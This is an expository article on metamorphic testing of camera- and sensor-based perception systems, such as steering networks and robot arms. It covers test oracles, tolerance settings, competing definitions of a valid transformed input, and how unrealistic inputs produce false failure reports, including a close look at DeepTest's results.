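# Realism and validity of transformed inputs in metamorphic testing of perception

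## Testing perception without known correct answers

Metamorphic testing checks software by running it on related inputs and comparing the results. It is used when the correct result for any single input is unknown or impractical to work out. Engineers apply it to perception systems, which turn data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, or directly into an action such as a steering angle. A typical test adds fog to a photograph of a road and checks whether a driving system still steers about the same way. If the angle changes a lot, the tester reports a failure. This failure indicates a fault in the system only if the system could receive such an image on the road and the original steering angle is still right for it.

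### The test oracle problem

Testing requires a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a calculation by hand. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) defines the test oracle problem as the situation where a program has no oracle or building one is practically impossible.

The oracle problem is severe in perception. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers 108,000 images an hour, and no specification gives the correct steering angle for any of them. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, an early tool for testing neural networks that steer cars, observed that writing such a specification would essentially mean recreating the logic of a human driver. People label recorded images with the angle the driver chose, but a newly made image has no such label. Even a good label is only one acceptable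 answer, since a car can safely take slightly different angles through the same bend. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) still lists the oracle problem as a major bottleneck in validating driving systems.

### Metamorphic relations

The method comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which used ordinary programs as examples. One program finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can check by eye that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. In the paper's example, a faulty program returns a distance of 34 from point c to point a. On a large network, a tester would have no obvious reason to doubt that number.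 Running the program from a to c, and over two parts of the path, exposes the error.

A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation: it states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. The original test input is the source input, and the transformed version is the follow-up input. In the notation that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, used for their tests with machine-generated rain and snow, slightly adapted, a relation has the form

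p(f_in(x)) = f_out(p(x)) for every input x.

Here p is the function the program should compute, f_in is the change to the input, and f_out is the expected change to the output. The tester cannot evaluate p, which is the oracle problem, but can run the actual program, q, on x and f_in(x) and check whether q(f_in(x)) = f_out(q(x)).

For example, the sine function satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), which gives a relation where f_in and f_out both flip the sign. It also satisfies sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), which gives a relation where f_in adds 2π and f_out changes nothing. Suppose a program returns 0.84 for x = 1 and −0.79 for x = −1. These outputs violate the first relation, so the tester knows that at least one is wrong without looking up either correct value. Satisfying a relation doesn't prove that the program is correct. A program that computes the cosine by mistake satisfies the second relation but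 fails the first, and a program that always returns 0 satisfies both.

For a steering network N, let f_in add rain to the image and let f_out leave the angle unchanged. The relation becomes N(rain(x)) = N(x), so the network should give the same angle for the same road in wet or dry weather. This relation has the same form as the sine relations, which are theorems that hold for every real number, but it is only as reliable as someone's judgement about how rain should affect steering.

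### How much deviation counts as a failure

Requiring identical steering predictions would be too strict, since a difference between 3.0 degrees on the dry image and 3.1 on the wet one is not an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore accepted any difference up to a fixed bound.

DeepTest used a different tolerance, tied to the errors that the network already makes. Let yᵢ be the human label for image i, oᵢ the network's prediction on the original image and tᵢ its prediction on the transformed one. The mean squared error on the n originals is MSE = (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − oᵢ)². The relation is then

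(yᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where the tester chooses λ. In words, the squared error on a transformed image may be at most λ times the average squared error on the originals.

Take four images with invented numbers, all angles in degrees:

| Image | Label | Prediction, dry | Squared error, dry | Prediction, rain | Squared error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
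| C | −6 | −4 | 4 | −2 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 |

The dry errors sum to 10, so the MSE is 2.5. Suppose also that on this road the car stays in its lane with an error of up to 3 degrees and leaves it with an error of 4 degrees or more. Only images C and D then show real faults. With λ = 1 the limit is 2.5 and the test flags all four images. The flags on A and B are false failure reports, which are violations that do not show a fault in the system. With λ = 5 the limit is 12.5 and the test flags exactly C and D. With λ = 10 the limit is 25 and the test flags only D, missing the fault on C.

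In practice the tester does not know which value of λ corresponds to the edge of the lane, and the choice of λ greatly affects the number of reports. On rainy images, Tian and colleagues counted 6,133 reports at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 10.

This tolerance needs labels for the source images, so it avoids the oracle problem only for the follow-up images, which inherit those labels. On B and C, the prediction moves by the same 2 degrees when rain is added, so a test that compares only the two predictions would give both the same result. Comparing with the label shows that C is the dangerous one, because the network was already 2 degrees off in the dry. The limit also grows with the network's own error, so a worse network faces a more lenient test. Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.05 for one of their networks, Rambo, and 0.10 for another, Epoch. At the same λ, the test therefore allows Epoch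 twice the squared error it allows Rambo.

### The condition behind a relation

Tuning λ cannot make up for a follow-up image that was a bad test. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) states the usual last step of the method, which is to conclude that the system is faulty if the inputs and outputs do not satisfy the relation. *Bug or not Bug?* more carefully concludes that there is a strong likelihood of a fault. Concluding that the system is faulty requires a premise that the usual form leaves out: a metamorphic relation specifies behavior only for follow-up inputs that the system could meet in the conditions it is designed for, and whose expected output the tester knows.

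A failed metamorphic test points to a fault in the program only if the transformed input is realistic and the expected relation still holds for it. Chen and colleagues' reversal test assumes that links run both ways, so they marked it as not applicable to directed graphs, where a link may run one way only. In a town with one-way streets, the way back can be longer than the way there, so a correct program would violate the relation. Tian and colleagues had the same difficulty with images, noting that after a 30-degree rotation the correct steering angle is no longer simple to define automatically. Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's synthetic fog and rain look unlike anything a camera would produce, which makes it difficult to determine whether the network or the test is at fault.

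A road vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which its driving system is specifically designed to function, a definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering society SAE. It includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Regulators have taken up the concept. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD, including road type, speed limits, weather and lighting, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

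If a shuttle bus's operational design domain (ODD) ends at 100 meters of visibility, a test image with fog that limits a driver's view to 40 meters falls outside it. Guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle to detect that its operating conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. The rule that the steering angle should stay the same therefore no longer applies. A changed angle on this image is not evidence of a fault, and a shuttle that kept driving normally would pass the test despite being at fault.

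The operational design domain (ODD) only partly determines whether a transformed input is valid, because it lists conditions, whereas a test consists of sensor data. The ODD may include light fog, for example, but the fog a program adds to an image may look unlike any real fog.

### Where a transformation acts

How likely that is depends partly on where the tester intervenes in the chain from world to software. The easiest place is the finished image. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested models that identify trash on the seabed, a field where labeled pictures are scarce. They rotated, scaled, sheared and shifted underwater photographs, or changed their contrast and resolution, and required the list of detected objects to stay the same. To keep the pictures realistic, they allowed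 only small changes, such as rotations of at most 5 degrees, and set their search to favor the smallest change that altered the output. Limiting the size of a change is sensible, but it does not guarantee a realistic result.

A tester can also alter sensor data while the machine is running, before the data reaches the software. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this on a Volkswagen Passat. Their program intercepted each camera image or laser (LiDAR) scan, altered it, and passed it on to the unmodified driving software. They allowed 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 per laser scan, far less than the roughly 36 seconds that one detailed snow model needed for a single scan. The live runs also showed that deviations measured on recorded images can be a poor guide to how the car will drive. One filter that sharpened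 edges barely changed the steering angle predicted on recorded images, yet at its highest severity the car crashed after 96 percent of the route. Simulated raindrops changed those predictions far more, but the car completed the route even at the highest severity.

The remaining option is to change the scene itself and record it with a real or simulated sensor. Shadows and hidden surfaces then follow from the geometry, so the tester doesn't have to add these effects separately. However, the tester needs control over the scene, which usually requires a simulator.

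*Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tests five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple", into movements of a robot arm. The usual oracle for such robots checks only the final state, so an arm that bumps into things on the way still passes. In the picking task, for example, the object must rise at least 2 centimeters and stay up for five consecutive frames.

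Valle and colleagues therefore compared whole trajectories in simulation, using five relations. Three require the arm's path to stay about the same when a synonym replaces the verb in the instruction, when an irrelevant object appears on the table, or when the light changes slightly. The other two require the path to change when the instruction is negated or when the target moves, in which case the path should shift roughly in proportion. The relations involving the irrelevant object, the light and the target change the scene. They measured the difference between paths with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

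They started from 1,864 runs that the usual oracle had passed and made five follow-ups of each, 9,320 in all. They then judged the violations at three tolerances:

| Tolerance | Violations that the usual oracle missed | Failures that only the usual oracle found | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

A loose tolerance removes most of the extra reports but lets many failed tasks through, the same trade-off that λ controls in DeepTest. The totals are a poor measure of the robots' quality because Valle and colleagues set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of distances from a preliminary analysis. For a relation that requires an unchanged path, roughly four in five pairs will exceed a limit at the 20th percentile, however good the model is. In a sample of 192 that two experts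 annotated, however, the relations often revealed detours, unstable control and collisions, which a check of the final state tends to miss.

Valle and colleagues call the violations potential faults, and this caution is needed. Adding an irrelevant object produced the highest violation rate in most combinations of model and task, but some of those violations may not be faults. They placed the object 10 centimeters from the target, and the strictest tolerance was also 10 centimeters. At that tolerance, an arm that swings slightly wider to avoid knocking over the new object could violate the relation, even though many people would call its behavior correct.

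## Valid, realistic, label-preserving and in-distribution inputs

Testers call a follow-up input valid when they consider it a fair test, but they disagree about what makes a test fair. One tester may accept a photograph of a snowy road because a driver could understand it, while another may reject it because the network never saw snow in training. Testers normally discard invalid inputs, so their definition of validity determines which failures a developer has to look at.

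### Why a network accepts any image

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input to traditional software as one that satisfies the program's preconditions. Such software can reject inputs that violate them. For example, a square-root function requires a non-negative input and raises an exception when called with −4.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, put the contrast formally. A specification S maps every input either to a result or to an error output e:

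S: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {e}.

A specification S requires a result for each input in a set V of valid inputs and an error e for every other input. A program that implements S first checks whether the input is in V, then runs either its main computation or its error handling. A neural network is a function N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ that usually has no error output, and it processes valid and invalid inputs through the same layers of arithmetic.

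An image classifier needs only an array of numbers of the right shape, so a classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an image is a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values from 0 to 255, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Nearly all of them look like static, yet a digit classifier assigns a digit to every one. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a valid test input, for software in general, as one that belongs to the input domain and that the software can execute. The second condition rules out almost nothing for a network, so someone has to define the input domain independently of the network.

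In metamorphic testing, the tester gets no exception when a transformation goes too far. If a fog effect turns a road photograph uniformly white, the steering network still returns an angle. That angle will probably differ from the one for the original photograph, so the test will record a violation.

A complete vehicle can include a check for unsuitable inputs that its network lacks. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a trained model from the component around it, which includes the code that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs. Each has its own operational design domain (ODD). In the paper's example, the component must handle takeoffs from airfields as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but the engineers have too little data from below sea level to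 train the model there. A takeoff at −500 feet is therefore a fair test only of the component, which has to keep that input away from the model and handle it another way.

### Four definitions of validity

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input for a deep learning system as one that human experts can recognize as part of the input domain, meaning that a person can confidently give it a label from that domain. For a digit reader, the labels are 0 to 9. The expert judges the image alone, without comparing it with the source image, and the label doesn't have to match the source's.

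The boundary of validity is hard to place because people can be more or less confident about what an image shows. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, contains series of generated images in which snow or a cartoon style gradually gets stronger. Its annotators chose among three answers, ranging from the class being clearly recognizable to the image clearly not showing it. At some point in such a series, most people can no longer name the object, and a tester who requires more confidence will set the boundary earlier.

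Dola and colleagues call an input valid if it is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the distribution the training data represent. They reason that training a network gives grounds to expect correct outputs only on inputs like the training data, so a developer can learn little about whether the training worked from a failure on other inputs. They used a second neural network to estimate p(x), how probable an input x is, and accepted x if p(x) ≥ τ. For a digit classifier, they chose the threshold τ that best separated pictures of digits from pictures of clothing.

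In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) call a pair of images valid if and only if the transformed image is a legitimate modification of its original. They worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose software looks for damage on power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and used an image generator to add the rain, fog and snow of a Canadian climate. Two labellers rejected images that had lost key parts of the equipment, or that showed heavy distortion, extreme colors, unnatural light or invented objects. Company experts then checked that defects in the remaining images, such as cracked insulators, were still visible and that no new ones had appeared. Applied this way, the definition requires both realism and label preservation.

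On a second, public dataset, Ghobari and colleagues used a much simpler rule. People had labelled each picture as showing a car or not, and a pair was valid if both pictures had the same label. A pair could therefore be valid even if the transformed picture was unrealistic or, in some cases, illegible. For example, if frost covers a photograph of a cat so thickly that nobody can tell what it shows, people will probably label it "not a car", the same as the original, and the pair will count as valid.

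Under a fourth definition, a follow-up input is valid if the system's sensor could record it in some situation that the ODD allows. If W is the set of those situations and s(w) is what the sensor records in situation w, then x′ is valid when x′ = s(w) for some w in W. How much this excludes depends on the system. According to *Road Vehicles*, the international standard for specifying ODDs, the ODD of a car with level 5 automation, the highest level, is unlimited. For such a car, everything that a camera could record on any road would be valid.

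### Label preservation

Of the properties that these definitions combine, label preservation is the one that most metamorphic relations use directly. Let f\* give the correct output for each input. A transformation T preserves the label of x if

f\*(T(x)) = f\*(x).

The equation contains no prediction, so whether it holds does not depend on the system being tested. It is easily confused with a requirement on the system. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) defines two such requirements, both limited to changes that do not affect human decisions. Correctness-preservation requires the network to perform at least as well on transformed images as on the originals, and checking it requires correct labels. Prediction-preservation requires the network to give the same outputs before and after the change, whether or not they are correct, so checking it requires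 no labels. A test of prediction-preservation is fair only if the transformation also preserves the label, because otherwise a perfect network would fail it.

Some transformations change a picture's label by design. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses standard image manipulations to test software that finds similar pictures, and its metamorphic relation assumes that each manipulation keeps the picture's category. One of them, MixUp, averages two pictures pixel by pixel. If a cat and a ship each contribute half, the usual label is also half cat and half ship, so no single category is correct. The paper therefore treats its failure counts for such mixtures as upper bounds.

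Other transformations break the equation by accident, and whether human judges can report this depends on how the question is worded. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) asked two assessors, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" If the class is 5, a "no" could mean that the image is an illegible smear or a clear 1. Under Riccio and Tonella's definition, the smear is invalid, but the 1 is valid with a changed label.

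*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) asked people whether each image showed the original label, the network's prediction, both or neither. If the answer is only the network's prediction, the network was right and the expected label no longer applied. An automatic check disagreed with the people on 178 of the 699 images, and in 79 of those cases it passed an image that no longer contained the original object. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) separate the properties further in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, where people score label preservation, realism and ambiguity individually.

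### Eight hard cases

The table shows whether each of eight images meets each of the four definitions of validity, is realistic and keeps its label. Each system is assumed to have been trained on ordinary photographs taken in clear weather, and to have an ODD that includes moderate snow but not white-outs. The training-data column also shows whether each image is in-distribution.

| Follow-up input and task | Expert can label it | Fits the training data | Legitimate modification | Can occur in the ODD | Realistic | Label preserved |
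|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with inverted colors; name the animal | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| House number 5 turned into a clean 1; read the digit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power line in a white-out; find damage | No | No | No | No | Yes | In the scene, not in the image |
| Snowflakes pasted into a living room; find the chairs | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Snowy road with the lane unchanged; drive | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steering yes, speed no |
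| Road photograph rotated by 30 degrees; steer | Objects yes, angle no | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Overturned truck, convincingly inserted; drive | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black image from a dead camera; drive | No | No | No | Depends on the ODD | Yes | No |

Several of these cases come from the literature. Riccio and Tonella use a digitally altered dog that people still recognize as an animal to show that realism and validity are different. They also found a house number that a test generator had changed from a 5 into what people read as a 1. Ghobari and colleagues' examples of invalid images include the white-out and a photograph with nonsensical snowflakes, though their snowflake photograph showed a power line outdoors.

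If "valid" has Riccio and Tonella's meaning, then validity, realism, label preservation and fit to the training data are four properties, none of which guarantees any other. The dog is valid and keeps its label, but it is neither realistic nor in-distribution. The house number is valid, realistic and in-distribution, but its label has changed. The white-out is realistic, but nobody can label it and it looks unlike the training data. In one sense it keeps its label, because the insulator behind the snow is still cracked.

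Finally, an image can be in-distribution but invalid or unrealistic. Riccio and Tonella found such images among the output of Sinvad, a test generator that makes new images with a neural network. Two automatic validators accepted the images as in-distribution, but people saw a patchwork of unrelated elements.

Even a perfect estimate of the training distribution would not make every in-distribution image realistic, because a network trained partly on simulator images has unrealistic images in its training distribution. A better estimate might still have rejected the patchwork, and Dola and colleagues acknowledge that estimates can be badly wrong. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles may rate pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those it was trained on. The researchers chose datasets without this problem. *TestifAI* (2026), a method for testing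 networks under combined perturbations, measures how far a set of altered images departs from the unaltered ones. This score has a similar limitation, because images with equal scores included some that people could identify and some that they could not.

Under the ODD definition, a valid input must be realistic, at least in the sense that a sensor could physically record it. It does not have to look realistic to a person, since a real photograph of an odd reflection can look fake.

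### What each definition gets wrong

A definition misclassifies an image if it admits the image when a violation on it would not indicate a fault, or excludes the image when a violation would.

Defining validity as recognition by an expert wrongly admits the changed house number. A classifier that reads the clean 1 as a 1 is correct, but it fails the test because the expected label is 5. Riccio and Tonella knew this and measured label preservation separately. Their definition also admits the inverted dog and the indoor snowflakes, which is a mistake only if the system will never have to handle such pictures. Weissl and colleagues consider recognizable but cartoon-like images arguably not valid as tests, which conflicts with Riccio and Tonella's definition. They have the better case for a classifier of holiday photographs, but a classifier that sorts everything people post online must handle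 drawings too. The definition wrongly excludes the image from the dead camera, which no expert can label but which a car must handle safely.

Defining validity as fit to the training data excludes the inputs a safety engineer most needs to test. It rejects the overturned truck because such events are rare, and the snowy road because the developer collected no images of snow. A developer could then dismiss every failure in snow as invalid, although the fault is the lack of snow in the training data. Dola and colleagues' argument is sound for judging how well a network learned from the data it had, but not for judging whether a car is fit for its ODD, which an approval authority wants to know. The definition can reject inputs over trivial differences. Riccio and Tonella's validators rejected many digits that people read easily, for instance because the background was not completely black, as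 it was in the training images. The definition also wrongly accepts the changed house number, because a clean 1 fits a collection of house numbers.

Ghobari and colleagues' definition catches the changed house number because it compares the two images. It suits tests that require an unchanged output, but its criteria fit the transformations they studied and don't suit every test. Rejecting invented objects makes sense when the generator should only add weather, but a test that deliberately inserts an overturned truck needs the new object. A legitimate change of weather can also change the right answer. Their experts would have no reason to reject well-made snow on a road, but a test that requires the same speed on that road is unfair. Deciding which changes are "legitimate" also takes a lot of judgement. After about three hours of training with written criteria, the two labellers still disagreed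 on about 13 percent of the images, which Ghobari and colleagues discarded.

The ODD definition correctly admits the truck and the snowy road and excludes the indoor snowflakes. It wrongly admits the changed house number, because a 1 is an ordinary sight for the camera and the definition ignores the source image. Any mistake in the ODD also makes the definition wrong. Kaakai and colleagues give examples from takeoff, where they describe the ODD only by altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). A takeoff at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet is within the permitted ranges, but in unusually warm air the model's response is wrong because the ODD omits air temperature. The ODD also wrongly excludes data from heavy cargo aircraft that exceed its Mach 0.4 limit during takeoff, which they often do, so the component will receive such data in service.

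### What a metamorphic relation needs

A fair metamorphic test needs only a follow-up input that the system could encounter and an expected output that the tester knows. None of the four definitions is both necessary and sufficient for such a test, but the properties they describe matter as evidence that these two conditions hold.

If an expert can read the right answer from an image, the image contains enough information for a system to find it too. Human recognition is therefore good evidence that it is reasonable to expect that answer from the system. Using human recognition as the test also fits the new UN rules, which require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, as UN News reported. A system that fails on a scene such a driver could handle is below that standard. A person's failure to recognize something is weaker evidence that the expected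 output is unreasonable, since a laser scanner may measure an obstacle that a person cannot see in the dark.

Realism is evidence that the system could encounter the input, and only the features that influence the output have to be realistic. Oddly shaped flakes in a simulated snowfall may not matter if the lane markings fade as they would in real snow. An input doesn't have to resemble the training data for the test to be fair, but knowing whether it does helps find the cause of a failure. A failure on an in-distribution image suggests that the network learned something wrong, while a failure on an out-of-distribution image may call for more data.

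What counts as a known output depends on the task. Snow on a straight road doesn't move the lane, so a steering relation can require the same angle as long as the lane remains visible, but the right speed is lower. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) classes the small corrections that keep a car in its lane as an operational function, and choosing the proper speed as a tactical one, like deciding whether to overtake.

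A relation for speed has to allow for this difference. Suppose a car drives at 80 km/h on the dry road and should slow to 50 in the snow. Requiring equal speeds would fail a system that slows to 50 and pass one that continues at 80. The tester can instead require that v(snow(x)) ≤ v(x), where v is the chosen speed. This relation doesn't need the label to be preserved, only the direction of the change to be known. It passes the system that slows to 50, but it still passes the one that continues at 80. To catch the second system, someone has to decide how much the car should slow, which requires knowledge about tires and braking distances that the pair of images doesn't provide.

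In object detection, the correct output is a list of objects and their bounding boxes, and the tester can calculate how some transformations should change it. Inserting an overturned truck should add one truck to the list and remove any objects it hides. The same image cannot be used with a relation that requires the steering to stay the same, because the car may have to stop or go around the truck.

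Rotating an image by 30 degrees moves the bounding boxes, and geometry gives their new positions approximately. If a pedestrian's upright box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the upright box that encloses the rotated one is 40·cos 30° + 100·sin 30° ≈ 85 pixels wide and 40·sin 30° + 100·cos 30° ≈ 107 high. A tight box around the pedestrian may be smaller, because a person does not fill the corners of a rectangle, so the relation needs a tolerance. Even with a good estimate of the output, the rotated image is an unfair test for a car, whose camera does not normally tilt that far. It may be a fair test for an aircraft, since Kaakai and colleagues list roll and pitch angles among the parameters of an ODD.

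If snow completely hides a distant pedestrian, she is still in the scene but no longer in the image, so the tester should not count the missed detection as an error. A test of the whole car can still use the scene, because the car ought to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance.

The purpose of a test determines which inputs are suitable. Functional testing checks how a system handles ordinary use, so its inputs should be possible within the ODD. Riccio and Tonella note that tiny pixel changes chosen to make a network fail rarely occur in the field unless a camera malfunctions, and they consider such changes more relevant to security testing. Weissl and colleagues similarly say that such attacks mainly assess robustness rather than functional behavior.

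In security testing, the attacker's abilities, rather than the ODD, determine which inputs are valid. Altering individual pixels requires access to the data between camera and network, whereas anyone on the street can put a sticker on a stop sign. Attackers have no reason to keep the image realistic or close to the training data, but the change must still preserve the label. If a sticker covers the sign so completely that no driver could recognize it, the attacker has effectively removed the sign, and the network's failure to detect it is not an error.

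Transformations can also simulate equipment failure, which Hu and colleagues include in what they call safety-related transformations. They selected these using a checklist of computer vision hazards that covers the light, the air, the object and the camera. Of its 1,470 entries, 954 were relevant to changes in single images, including an out-of-focus camera. By this standard, 45 of the 50 transformations in two widely used collections were safety-related.

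The expected output may stay the same when an image is mildly blurred, but it must change when the camera fails. The guidance for the UN rules treats normal, critical and failure situations separately, according to the website GlobalAutoRegs. For automated parking, the European Commission requires a vehicle that sustains recognized damage to go directly to a minimal-risk condition, in practice a safe stop. A metamorphic relation for camera failure can therefore replace any source image with a black one and require the car to stop safely. The black image is then a fair test of the vehicle, even though no expert could label it and it resembles nothing in the training data.

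## How invalid inputs produce false failure reports

A metamorphic test of a steering network ends with two numbers, for example 2 degrees on the original photograph and 9 degrees on a foggy version of it. To conclude from these numbers that the network is faulty, the tester has to accept four premises:

1. The input can occur. The car's camera could record this foggy image somewhere in the car's ODD.
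2. The expected output is unchanged. An angle of about 2 degrees is still right in the fog.
3. The tolerance is right. A sound network would not give answers 7 degrees apart on these two images.
4. The deviation matters. An error of 7 degrees on this image would affect how the car drives.

The violation shows a fault in the car only if all four premises are true. The tester has to choose a number for the tolerance, but the method doesn't require anyone to examine the other three.

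### A false report for each premise

Suppose a damage detector mistakes a nonsensical snowflake in Ghobari and colleagues' power-line photograph for a crack in an insulator. The test records a failure, even though no camera will ever take that picture. Ghobari and colleagues call such failures spurious errors. They add that testing impossible inputs takes time away from testing possible ones, so real flaws can go undetected.

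A transformation that looks harmless can still change the correct output. Tian and colleagues illustrate one of DeepTest's false reports with a road photograph shifted by 50 pixels horizontally and 50 vertically. The relation requires the steering angle to stay the same. But if the shift moves the road to the right in the picture, the car appears to be too far left or pointing too far left, so steering slightly right is sensible. Tian and colleagues judged the network's output on the shifted image to be safe.

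If the tolerance is too strict, a test reports ordinary imprecision as failure. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes tests of cooperative perception, in which several vehicles pool their laser scans to detect objects. Requiring identical detections before and after a change would produce many false positives, because detected positions drift slightly. The paper's tool therefore compares detection accuracy and allows some difference.

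In a simulator, the tolerance also has to exceed the random variation between runs. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) compares two versions of a driving system by how strongly each violates a relation. Whenever the two versions differed by more than 0.2, the researchers reran the case three times and took the median. Of the 412 differences that first exceeded 0.2, 53 (12.9 percent) fell below it after the reruns. Those 53 were false reports caused by the simulator's instability.

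Finally, a network can give a clearly wrong output without any effect on the car, as with the simulated raindrops in Lambertenghi and colleagues' road tests. The researchers found the same mismatch with laser scans, where the car did not always fail when its object detector was badly degraded and sometimes failed when it was not. At intensity 1, one alteration that only modestly affected the detector ended a run after 10 percent of the route.

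Other studies suggest that harmless deviations are the rarer problem. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared a steering network's errors on fixed images with its lane keeping in simulated driving. The two results often disagreed, but no scenario combined acceptable driving with unacceptable error on the images. They usually disagreed because small errors added up until the car left its lane. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) found that all 32 kinds of perturbation it tried caused failures of the whole driving system as well as of its components.

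These findings don't show that every single-image violation is dangerous. The 2019 comparison used the average error over a scenario, whereas a metamorphic test usually judges one image at a time. At 30 frames per second, a wrong steering angle on one frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, and the next frame may correct it. The timing of an error matters too. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), two networks had similar errors on recorded images, but one, which had made a large mistake in a turn, crashed in every trial, while the other completed most of them.

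### DeepTest's 6,339 reports

Tian and colleagues' 2017 results show how much a headline count can depend on a premise that nobody checked. With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviors in three steering networks. The authors then went through the reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2 percent, to be false:

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All reports | Judged false | Share false |
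|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (blur, brightness, shift and others) | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Combinations found by search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |
| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 | 2.1% |

(The paper's running text swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its tables agree with each other.)

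The Rambo network produced 4,112 of the reports in fog, or 65 percent of the total. A strict tolerance does not explain this. With Rambo's mean squared error of 0.05, a report at λ = 5 requires a squared error above 0.25, or an error above 0.5. On the scale the networks use, 1 stands for 25 degrees, so Rambo's angle had to differ from the human driver's by more than 12.5 degrees. Loosening the tolerance further, to λ = 10, raises fog's share of all reports from 70 to 81 percent. Fog still produces 2,801 reports at that setting, while the simple transformations produce only 3.

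Rambo may be poor at driving in fog, or the artificial fog may have given it unrealistic input. Unlike the other two networks, Rambo takes as input the differences among three consecutive images, so any effect that changes those differences alters its entire input. Real fog makes the differences fainter. If the artificial fog also varied from frame to frame in a way that real fog does not, it would have added apparent motion that does not occur on real roads. The published counts are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

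DeepTest did have a filter against doubtful transformations. It kept a transformation, at a given strength, only if the network's average error on the transformed images stayed close to its average error on the originals:

|MSE(transformed) − MSE(original)| ≤ ε, with ε = 0.03 for the counts above.

Tian and colleagues applied this filter only to the simple transformations. They exempted rain and fog because they assumed these leave the correct angle unchanged, and exempted the combinations because the filter could not isolate one transformation in a mixture. In a retraining experiment in the same paper, Epoch's error was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones. The difference of 0.08 is well over the limit, so the filter would have removed all the fog reports for Epoch.

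Applying the filter to fog would not have been a good solution, though, because the filter measures the network's own error. It removes transformations that change the correct output, but also those that expose a serious weakness in the network. A network that drove off the road in every foggy image would pass the test, because the filter would discard the fog transformation. Tian and colleagues had a reasonable argument that fog leaves the correct steering angle unchanged, but that argument does not establish whether a camera could record these particular images.

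Their manual check also did not cover whether the transformed image could occur. They marked a report as false when the network's output was in fact safe, a judgement they describe as subjective and approximate. That judgement covers the expected output, the tolerance and, to some extent, whether the deviation matters. But a steering angle that leads off the road is unsafe in any picture that shows a road, however odd the fog looks. This may be why fog has the lowest share of false reports, although Zhang and colleagues later disputed its realism.

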